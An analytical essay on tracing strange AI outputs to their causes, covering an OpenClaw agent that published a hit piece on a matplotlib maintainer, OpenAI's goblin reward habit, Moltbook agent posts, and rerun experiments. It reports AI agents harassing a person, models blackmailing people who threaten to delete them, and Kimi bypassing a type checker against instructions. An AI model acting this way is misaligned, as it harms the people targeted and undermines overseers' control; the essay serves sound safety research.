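Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It claimed that he had rejected the code because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

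Readers disagreed about who had written it. Willison (2026) thought the agent was running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use online accounts and carry out tasks, and was autonomous enough to have responded by itself. 404 Media was more doubtful, because people had recently been passing off their own posts on Moltbook as the work of agents.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", The Decoder reported. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's persona file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and then sent mostly short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported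 the angry reactions, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional".

The persona file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, swear when appropriate and never let people or AI systems intimidate it. The agent was also supposed to stop hedging and never open with "Great question" or "I'd be happy to help". These instructions cancel several polite habits that post-training gives an assistant. But the file also called for "charm over cruelty", and its section "The Only Real Rule" began with an instruction not to be an asshole.

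Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary SOUL.md was. It contained no jailbreaks, the elaborate tricks people often use to get round a model's training and make it misbehave. The file described a proud and combative character, and the blog post reads like something such a character would write after a rejection.

The origin of that character is less clear. OpenClaw's standard persona file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator doesn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech appeared, but said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. Some lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God", while others resemble AI writing. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added some of them while revising its instructions.

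Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent acted without direct orders at 75 per cent. The rejected code, the attack and a later apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced the research and two long posts faster than a person could have. The posts also had the formatting and steady pacing typical of AI text, while the operator's statement was rambling and misspelled. The agent's posts used straight apostrophes, and the operator's statement used curly ones.

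None of this rules out a human instruction. The AI-style prose shows that a model wrote the post, but not what instructions it was given. The operator is anonymous, hasn't released full activity logs, and could have sent messages at any time during those 59 hours. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the surrounding denials suggest that a "not" is missing.

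To test the role of the persona file, researchers could run agents with OpenClaw's standard file and with MJ Rathbun's, reject their code many times, and count the personal attacks. They would have to repeat this with several models, because the operator had switched between models from different companies. The file is a good explanation of the post's tone, but until someone runs this experiment, we won't know how often it would lead to a personal attack.

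### A training reward: OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was harmless, but OpenAI's unusually detailed account of it, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), shows how a developer can trace an odd output back through several stages of training.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Increases this large across a whole product suggested a cause rather than chance, but OpenAI didn't find them especially alarming and didn't pursue the matter for some months.

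The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins were appearing. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension and enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the goblins should have been spread more evenly if the models had merely been copying an internet fashion.

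This evidence pointed to the Nerdy personality but didn't show whether its instructions or its training caused the mentions of goblins. A prompt that asks for playful language could produce them by itself, much as Grok's instructions produced political monologues. But the prompt couldn't explain the third of the mentions that came from conversations without it, or why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

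OpenAI therefore examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Because the task was the same, the creature answers couldn't score higher just by appearing in easier tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. An unbiased reward would have done so in about half of them.

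The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but training on one kind of prompt can change replies to others. To see whether the habit had spread, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though they started much lower without the prompt.

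OpenAI then searched the supervised fine-tuning data of its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing the words "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

These examples suggest a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers happen to mention a goblin. Reinforcement learning makes those answers more common. Developers then reuse the model's answers as demonstrations, so the next round of training teaches the habit again by imitation.

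Training each model on the previous one's replies can compound a habit, as some invented figures show. Suppose one reply in 10,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of reinforcement learning triples the rate. If every new model started at the original rate, each would finish at 3 in 10,000. If each model instead picked up the previous one's rate from its replies, the second would finish at 9 and the third at 27. Removing the reward would stop the growth, but a fourth model would still start at 27 unless developers also filtered the data.

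OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, and filtered training examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, as we would expect if the habit had entered through reused text.

OpenAI resorted to an instruction to keep GPT-5.5 from bringing up goblins in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so users can see the model's habit for themselves. Whereas removing Grok's faulty instructions stopped its strange behaviour, removing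 the goblin instruction should bring the behaviour back, because the model learned it in training.

The audit is the most thorough investigation of these cases because it traced the word from users' conversations to the rewards and then to the training data. But OpenAI was investigating itself, and outsiders can't check its records. The comparison of rewards also shows only a correlation. The Nerdy reward might have favoured a wider kind of whimsy that included goblins. To prove the cause, OpenAI would have to train two models that differed only in that reward, and it reported no such experiment. It also changed the reward and the data together, so a later decline in goblins wouldn't show which change had more effect.

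### Cases without a full explanation

People can easily misidentify the model behind a strange output, as a viral video from September 2026 shows. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a user asking ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter "e" occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled out the word with all four, and kept repeating three. It also identified itself as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass difficult questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so here. The reply corrected the misidentification but didn't explain why the assistant kept repeating a wrong answer, when earlier assistants had often abandoned correct ones under much less pressure.

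The same month, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, 2026). In one, a model under test made files and tried to upload them to the internet so that it could cite them as sources (Kitson, *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI*, 2026). A reward for well-referenced answers could encourage this, but that's only a guess.

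One fault in Grok remains unexplained. PC-Tablet's *xAI Grok Chatbot Spits Out Gibberish After Generation Glitch Hits Web Users* reports that people who asked ordinary questions on Grok's website received broken sentences and links to academic papers about reinforcement learning. Grok worked normally on X, and starting a new chat usually solved the problem. xAI called it an isolated generation error, which describes the symptom but not the cause. The article suggests a wrong temperature setting or a faulty server update, since xAI had just introduced a new model, but offers no evidence for either. If both services used the same model, the normal replies on X make it unlikely that training had given it a general tendency to produce gibberish.

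| Cause | Telltale evidence | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Users provoke the chatbot | The company reports a coordinated attack, and many people suspect "repeat after me" requests | Tay, 2016 |
| Someone changes the standing instructions | Unrelated users suddenly get the same irrelevant subject, and this stops when the old prompt returns | Grok, May 2025 |
| Instructions tell the chatbot to match its context | Replies take on the tone of earlier posts, and tests of single lines identify the culprits | Grok, July 2025 |
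| A web search returns bad material | The answer repeats a recent story about the chatbot | Grok 4's surname, July 2025 |
| A long or hostile conversation, perhaps with incomplete training | Trouble grows over many turns or follows a provocation | Sydney, 2023 |
| A persona file describes a combative character | The post fits the file, which contains no jailbreak | The matplotlib agent, 2026 |
| A training reward favours a habit | The habit grows across models, earns higher scores and appears without the original prompt | OpenAI's goblins, 2025–26 |
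| Unknown | The fault affects one website, and the company names only the symptom | Grok's gibberish |

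## Moltbook: were the agents' strange posts their own?

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are meant to post. Within days of its launch in late January 2026, agents there had debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed a private language and declared humanity obsolete. Many readers thought the screenshots showed what assistants say when no person is talking to them. Tens of thousands of agents posted under roughly the same conditions, so the forum is a much larger test of that idea than any single outburst. But researchers could read only the posts, not the prompts that produced them.

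### How a post reaches the forum

Agents usually reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, the software that the matplotlib agent used. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Passau, describes the process. The owner installs OpenClaw, which runs continuously on the owner's machine, and gives the agent a persona file, SOUL.md. The agent then installs a text file of instructions from Moltbook, called a "skill", and registers. The owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The skill includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at set intervals. At each heartbeat the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat.

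Even when nobody was typing to the model, its input included text from several people. The owner supplied the persona file, Moltbook's developers supplied the checklist, and other agents or their owners supplied the feed. Moltbook's skill file also suggested subjects, such as something the agent had helped "your human" with that day, or life as an agent.

People can intervene more directly. In *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a range from letting an agent post whatever it likes, through suggesting a subject, to dictating the text word for word. A person can also post without a model, because Moltbook has an interface for programs that accepts posts from anyone with an agent's key. Li recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that Moltbook left its database unsecured at first, which exposed the keys of about 1.5 million agents. The database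 linked these agents to only about 17,000 human accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that almost every owner's X account was linked to a single agent, but most of those accounts had neither a picture nor a bio, so one person could have opened several.

Alexander points out, though, that comments appeared too fast and in too great a number for people to have typed them all. When he sent his own agent, a copy of Claude, to the forum, it wrote comments much like the others. Models evidently produce this kind of text with little help, but Alexander warns that any particularly interesting post might still have started with a person.

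### What the posting times show

Li tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classified agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

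The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear. The remaining authors, 82 per cent of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, none of which began with a clearly autonomous agent. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with accounts that had irregular posting times. Hostility to humans began with an account in the unclear group, but Li attributes it to people because it fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts after a shutdown of the forum. Talk of "my human" came from Moltbook's suggestions, and the origin of the secret-language posts remains uncertain.

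That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because few agents were clearly autonomous. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. If we picked four classifiable authors at random, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent. The search for first posts also relied on keywords, and it counted "humans are" as a sign of hostility, so a post saying that humans are kind would have matched. The fall after the shutdown isn't decisive either, because "my human" posts fell almost fourfold and Li doesn't attribute those to owners.

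Irregular timing can also arise without any human involvement. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with the same probability *p* each time. Its long-run coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. To get below 0.5, it must post at more than three heartbeats in four. Li's autonomous group therefore leaves out agents that post more selectively, even though we might expect an agent with something of its own to say to post that way.

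Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the fortnight Li studied. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for five days before the change and five days after it would score 1.24. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even if its owner had never intervened.

Zerhoudi and colleagues made a similar calculation for the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study, and 99 were irregular. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. Zerhoudi's team takes irregularity as a sign of scripts that work in bursts, while Li takes it as a sign of people. Zerhoudi's team also used a lower threshold (0.7) than Li and included comments, which Li left out because agents often write them in reaction to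 others. Still, irregular timing doesn't mean that somebody was prompting each post.

Li's main evidence for the method comes from the shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that people were actively running the agents with irregular timing.

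This is reasonable evidence that their owners were paying attention, but an owner who quickly reconnects an agent isn't necessarily writing its posts. The outage may also have created some of the irregularity. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention correcting for the outage. An agent that otherwise posts every four hours would score 1.55 if one of its 20 gaps lasted 48 hours.

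The reported details of the shutdown are inconsistent. Li calls it a 44-hour outage, but the start and end times given are about 68 hours apart. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of security risks on Moltbook by 10a Labs, recorded bursts of spam for more than three hours after the forum had supposedly gone offline. Li also writes in one place that the irregular agents came back first, and in another that the regular ones did. Li notes that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

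Other evidence offers little support for the timing classes. Irregular agents weren't noticeably more likely to use promotional language or report finished tasks, and their owners' X accounts didn't differ either. Both comparisons came out at 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Li suggests that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That may be true, but then almost all the support for the timing classes has to come from the shutdown. One result is more favourable to Li. When software grouped the posts by meaning, some groups of repetitive spam came entirely from irregular accounts.

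Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents in the Wild* that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which they take as indirect evidence that owners ran most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so laptops that are off at night would produce the same daily pattern.

Posting times are evidence of what triggered a post, but not of who chose its content. If an owner writes "found a religion" in SOUL.md, the agent may post about it at regular intervals, although the religion was the owner's idea. An agent that chooses its own subjects will post irregularly if its owner types "post something" at odd hours. The founder of Crustafarianism could be either kind of agent. Li thinks the founding announcement, with its "63 Prophet seats", reads like human writing, but a language model could easily have produced it. The agent's owner says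 it all happened "while I slept". Alexander doubts this but admits he has no conclusive evidence.

### Why counts of hostility differ

The most famous posts called for the end of humanity, but such posts were rare. Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts from the first nine days for keywords and found 13,644 friendly to humans and 646 hostile, a ratio of 21 to 1. Nearly 90 per cent of the posts were neither. The hostile posts were often satirical. Moltbook suggested that agents write about helping their humans, which may have raised the friendly count.

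The Passau team got much higher figures because it counted different things. It applied five labels to about 2.5 million posts and comments. The "toxic" label covers insults, harassment and hate speech. "Manipulative" includes flattery used as pressure, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, and "malicious" includes scams and leaks of private data. 10a Labs used nearly the same definitions on 228,684 posts.

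| Label | Passau: posts and comments, 40 days | 10a Labs: posts only, 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| All harmful items | 27.6% | 18.3% |

The two studies' figures are nearly the same for plain rudeness, the measure closest to a lack of manners. They differ most for malice, where the Passau figure is almost five times as high. Comments and the longer period may account for some of this gap. The methods also differed: Zerhoudi and colleagues gave each item the label of the hand-labelled examples closest to it in meaning, while 10a Labs used a language model to classify each post and had an expert review those labelled malicious. 10a Labs also warns that its manipulative class may include too much.

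These figures are all consistent with the 21-to-1 ratio. An insult aimed at another agent is toxic but not anti-human, and an agent could praise its owner while promoting a scam. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* gives an even smaller figure, just over 2 per cent, because it counts only attempts to manipulate other agents through hidden instructions.

A single operator can also distort a count. On 31 January two accounts, probably run by the same person, posted 5,295 messages containing the words "No more humans", 4,999 of them within one minute. That is eight times the number of hostile posts that Zhang and colleagues found in the whole nine days, so either their archive or their keyword search must have missed most of the flood. Counting all these messages would have made a rare theme look fairly common, even though the number of agents hostile to people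 would have been the same.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5 per cent of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items. One of the ten mostly repeated near-identical text, and over 90 per cent of the output of two others was harmful. Michael Riegler of Simula, a Norwegian research institute, says the most prolific manipulators, including accounts named "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan", "were instructed to have this behaviour". The names make that likely but don't prove what the prompts said.

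The scoring system then made some of the least representative posts the most visible. The four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data had between about 586,000 and 731,000 points each, although they counted only 27,269 agents on the forum. Three of the four, posted by the accounts SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, called for agents to awaken or become autonomous. Li identifies these accounts as part of a bot farm that wrote about a third of the comments collected up to 5 February, often within seconds of one another. Anyone who judged the agents by the top posts would have been judging mostly the work of people trying to game the scores.

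Hostility did sometimes spread from one agent to another. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, although agents rarely escalated a quarrel and tended to withdraw. Toxic comments also seem to have been much more common under toxic posts than elsewhere. Only about 3 per cent of all items were toxic, but 29.8 per cent of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues emphasise how low the second figure is, and infer that the toxicity usually came from the commenter. But the preceding text also influenced these agents, much as it influences a base model.

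### What changed with the instructions

Moltbook changed its instruction files six times during the Passau study. Agents downloaded the files automatically, so each change was a rough experiment on the whole forum. When new agents got a daily limit, the average number of actions on their first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community cut such posts there from 24,055 a day to 4,167. A later update required agents to solve a puzzle before posting but also encouraged them to follow more accounts, and the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent. The number of posts roughly halved after the last change, which added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed.

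Zerhoudi and colleagues report that other traits stayed the same. The agents kept their flattering tone, used much the same vocabulary in every community and mostly described themselves as AI assistants or helpers. The researchers attribute these habits to the models, and they attribute the changes in volume and spam to the instructions.

This division is plausible, because post-training rewards a helpful, agreeable manner and thousands of unconnected owners are unlikely to have all asked for it. But none of the six changes told the agents to be blunt, so the experiment shows only that rules about posting didn't affect their tone, not how easily a direct instruction could have changed it. The researchers also attribute to the model the agents' habit of never returning to threads they had started, although the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies until about 1 March, a few days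 before the study ended.

A classifier found disagreement in only 0.01 per cent of the links between the agents' comments and the messages they answered. Courtesy may explain part of this, but in 64.6 per cent of cases the comment had no argumentative connection with the earlier message, so there was little to disagree about.

The imitation websites that soon surrounded Moltbook are a better sign that the default manner persisted. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander's second essay, describes AgentChan, an agents' version of the notoriously abusive forum 4chan. The agents there copied 4chan's formatting but weren't especially offensive. This is one blogger's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that a setting can change the form of a post without changing its tone, even if persona selection would lead us to expect both to change.

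Owners' instructions didn't fully determine what agents posted either. *MoltNet* found that agents matched their declared personas only weakly, and less so as they interacted more. After a post won many votes, an agent posted more often and drifted further from its persona. An agent can therefore depart from its owner's description by adapting to what other accounts reward, without having ideas of its own.

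### When role-play has real effects

After the forum's first weekend, Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". He thinks the typical agent is following a prompt such as "write something interesting", and that the result sometimes surprises its owner. If he's right, the owner asked for something that would attract attention, and the model chose the lobster religion or the manifesto. The owner would have influenced the post less than by dictating it, but more than most readers of the screenshots imagined.

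His direct evidence about prompts comes from only four people or agents who were willing to discuss theirs, and most of those prompts amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". He acknowledges that this is a small sample and that owners who publish their prompts may not be typical. The most striking posts could all have come from more specific instructions.

Alexander also argues that role-play can be harmful. He imagines a performer at a Renaissance fair who keeps asking what a real barbarian would do and ends up robbing the bank and overthrowing the mayor. At that point it hardly matters whether the performer is pretending. He therefore asks whether a post has real causes, such as an actual task behind an agent's complaint about work, and real effects outside the forum.

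Most of the plots failed this test. Agents founded religions, states and political movements but rarely kept them going. Three agents discussed a strike for 1 March, and Alexander said he would change his mind if it took place. Posting dropped sharply at about that time, but Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the drop to the new line in the checklist. Outside the forum, the matplotlib agent's attack did have a real effect on a person, whatever part its operator played.

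Alexander expects the failures to be temporary. He blames them on the agents' limited ability to carry out long tasks. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks that take a human about four hours, and that this limit doubled every five months. At that rate, it would have reached about 12 hours by October 2026. He theorizes that pretended plotting by more capable agents would turn into real plotting unless their training stopped them, but he doesn't know whether it would. The agents might stop pretending once the plotting could do damage, or training that works well in ordinary chats might work less well in such a different setting. In *The Assistant Axis*, assigned roles drew out harmful answers, which is some reason to worry about the second possibility.

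## What a strange output lets us infer

Post-training makes hostility rare unless someone asks for it, so when an assistant is hostile, many people assume, often correctly, that someone asked it to be. How much we can trust this assumption depends on how often the model is hostile without being asked, how often people ask it to be hostile, and how the output reached us.

### The argument in numbers

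Bayes' rule combines these rates. Once we have seen a hostile reply, the odds that someone asked for it are

P(instruction) × P(hostile | instruction) : P(no instruction) × P(hostile | no instruction)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains an instruction to be hostile, from the user or the operator, and that it works half the time. Without an instruction, the model turns hostile once in 100,000 conversations. (All these figures are invented, since no developer seems to have published such rates.) Then 100,000 conversations produce about 50 hostile replies that someone asked for and one that nobody did. The table compares this case with two others in which people ask just as often.

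| Behaviour | Requested, per 100,000 | Unprompted, per 100,000 | Chance that someone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility in ordinary conversations | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Hostility in long or distressed conversations | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| A common oddity | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

With these figures, an instruction is the more likely cause only if the behaviour appears without one in fewer than about 1 in 2,000 conversations. The argument therefore works only for traits that training suppresses. It fails for the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models, which training encouraged, and for Gemma's expressions of despair, which were common after a simulated user had rejected its answers several times.

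Training also affects how much we can learn from a hostile reply. In the earlier example of the rude complaint, an instruction made hostility 3.3 times as likely before training and about 250 times as likely after training with β = 0.5. Hostility was therefore much stronger evidence of an instruction after training, even though the instruction produced it less often.

The unprompted rate must be the rate for the model in question. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice may be malicious without being asked, so the standard assistant's rate would be misleading. A single reply is also a poor guide to the rate, because it is only one of the many replies the model could have written. Lin recommends varying the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, before drawing conclusions about a model's tendencies.

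### Between an order and no order

Real cases aren't always clearly instructed or unprompted. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined an OpenClaw installation much as police examine a suspect's computer. They suggest classifying each of an agent's actions as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate.

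The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh shows why the middle ground matters. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent attacked without direct orders at 75 per cent, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat session at 5 per cent. He therefore considers an attack without orders nearly four times as likely as one the operator directed, whereas the odds in the table's first row are 50 to one in favour of instruction.

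The two estimates don't conflict, because MJ Rathbun wasn't an ordinary assistant. Its combative persona file made it more likely to attack without being ordered to, and its operator sent only short, infrequent messages, which made an order less likely. But the persona file was also a kind of instruction, so we could reasonably say the attack came from an ambiguous instruction.

Part of Shambaugh's evidence for a human author is weaker than it looks. He cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure for the share of classifiable accounts that posted at irregular times, and irregular timing doesn't establish who wrote the posts.

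### From a billion conversations to one screenshot

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion conversations would contain about 10,000 unprompted hostile replies, along with 500,000 that people had requested. The low rate therefore doesn't disprove a user's claim that they did nothing to provoke the model. The user has better evidence than we do, because they know what they typed. They can rule out their own instruction as the cause, but not one in the operator's system prompt, as Grok's users discovered in May 2025.

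The public sees only the replies that people choose to post. If people choose by the text alone and post one in a thousand of each kind, 500 requested replies and 10 unprompted ones appear, so the odds are still 50 to 1. Choosing the most shocking replies doesn't change the odds if both kinds are equally shocking.

But people who post a reply also decide how much of the conversation to show, so a screenshot with no visible instruction may still show a reply that someone requested. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tenth of the people who requested hostility crop out the request, and that others forge 40 screenshots without using a model. There are now 100 screenshots with no visible instruction, of which 50 show requested replies, 40 are forgeries and only 10 show unprompted hostility. When a hostile reply goes viral, we therefore need to consider whether a person wrote it, as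 well as whether someone told the model to be hostile or it was hostile unprompted.

Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher investigated the most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. The researcher traced two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Li credits Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with a similar investigation.

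In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to collect public reports more systematically. They looked for AI systems that acted against people's wishes or concealed what they were doing, behavior that overlaps only partly with hostility. They gathered 3.39 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model picked out 183,420 possible reports, and a stronger one found clear evidence in 895 of these, which described 698 separate incidents.

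The researchers collected screenshots, which people can doctor, and the public links that chatbots create for sharing a conversation, which they consider impossible to fake. A genuine link may still leave out instructions that the user has stored elsewhere. To reduce fakes, the researchers had the stronger model give lower scores to jokes, promotions and anything an ordinary error could explain. They acknowledge that some false reports may have got through.

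We can't calculate a rate from the 698 incidents because nobody knows how many conversations people didn't post about. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while possible reports rose only 1.7-fold, so more posting doesn't fully explain the increase. Models may have been behaving worse, or more people may have been using agents such as OpenClaw, which can do more damage than a chatbot.

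The highest-scoring incident was the attack on Shambaugh. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say it went against the operator's intentions, but their evidence of those intentions is largely the operator's unverified statement.

### Instruction or trolling

A novelist and a troll can both ask a model for a speech declaring humanity obsolete and receive the same text. The novelist wants lines for a villain, while the troll wants to alarm people who don't know that anyone requested it. Since the text is equally likely in both cases, by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that the request came from the novelist rather than the troll. An insult with a joke in it doesn't help us tell them apart either, because novelists write jokes too.

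Evidence about the person's intent has to come from outside the output. The most useful evidence is usually what they did with the text. Cropping out the request and posting the speech as the model's own opinion suggests a different purpose from putting it in a novel. The person's other posts and any product they are selling can also help.

The Shamblog weighs evidence of this sort about MJ Rathbun's operator. Within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which a troll could have profited from. Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists probably created it. He also thinks a troll would have had little reason to expect the post to go viral, and wouldn't have let the agent apologise and leave everyone else alone. This is modest evidence against a troll, since one might well stop after a single success.

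A harmful output is still harmful if someone requested it. The attack put Shambaugh's reputation at risk whether or not the operator ordered it. He points out that if the operator did, agents have made targeted harassment easy and hard to trace, and if nobody did, software has attacked a person for getting in its way.

Even if somebody told the model to write the attack, its compliance is a finding that needs explaining. Writing insults for a fictional innkeeper is good service, but we would want a model to refuse to research a real programmer and publish an attack on him, even under a direct order. A developer can measure how often the model refuses by sending it the same request many times.

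The right fix for a strange output depends on its cause. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which corrupted shared memory looked like a misaligned model. An operator who blames the model may retrain it instead of isolating the memory. The survey also warns that operators may blame a user's instruction when the text that caused the output came from an untrusted tool. That text can include instructions that a third party hid in a web page without the user's or operator's knowledge.

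### How to check a particular case

An investigator should first get the full context, which is everything the model read before it replied. For a chatbot, this includes the system prompt, the whole conversation and any search results. For an OpenClaw agent, Gruber and Hilgert found most of it in one hidden folder, which holds the persona file, the agent's notes and transcripts of its sessions. If the context is complete and contains no request for hostility, we can rule out a direct order as the cause.

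An OpenClaw agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a temporary helper whose transcript labels the agent's messages as coming from the "user". Someone who read only that transcript could easily conclude that a person had given the order. OpenClaw also doesn't store the exact text it assembled for the model at each step, and the agent may have changed its notes since. Failing to find an instruction is therefore weaker evidence that there was none than it would be in a short chat.

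The next check is to remove the suspicious part of the context and run the model again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment by Hopman and others on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86 to 18 per cent. The instruction had a large effect even though it never mentioned blackmail, but it wasn't the only cause, because the model still blackmailed people in some runs without it.

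*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. An AI investigator searches a model's replies for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and samples 30 new replies to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. It runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, and a separate AI judge assesses how well the results support the proposed explanation. One investigation traced a coding error by Gemma to misleading parameter names. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes a related method, which uses a classifier to detect a trait in the output and looks for the parts of the prompt that caused it. This method needs a good classifier, and a classifier for hostility would have to distinguish an insult from a quotation of one.

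Thirty reruns are enough to detect a drop in blackmail from 86 to 18 per cent, or from about 26 cases to 5, but too few to measure rare behaviour. If a model stays polite in all 30, its true rate of hostility could still be almost 10 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 polite replies in a row. So a few polite reruns after removing an instruction can show that it had a large effect, but they can't rule out rare hostility without it.

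Reading a model's internal activity isn't yet a good substitute for rerunning the model. Karvonen and colleagues asked AI predictors whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Predictors with tools for reading the model's activity did no better than those that saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually contained descriptions of both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Most of the behaviours in the test were simple, though, and the tools may be more useful for subtler ones.

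An investigator can rule out the persona as the cause if the attacks continue at the same rate with OpenClaw's standard persona file. Removing the combative lines from the original file one by one, to see whether attacks become less frequent, would tell the investigator more. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar experiment, in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small code change but a type checker blocked it because of errors already in the code. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi bypassed the checker against instructions. The researchers reasoned that if Kimi was avoiding work, it would do this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did.

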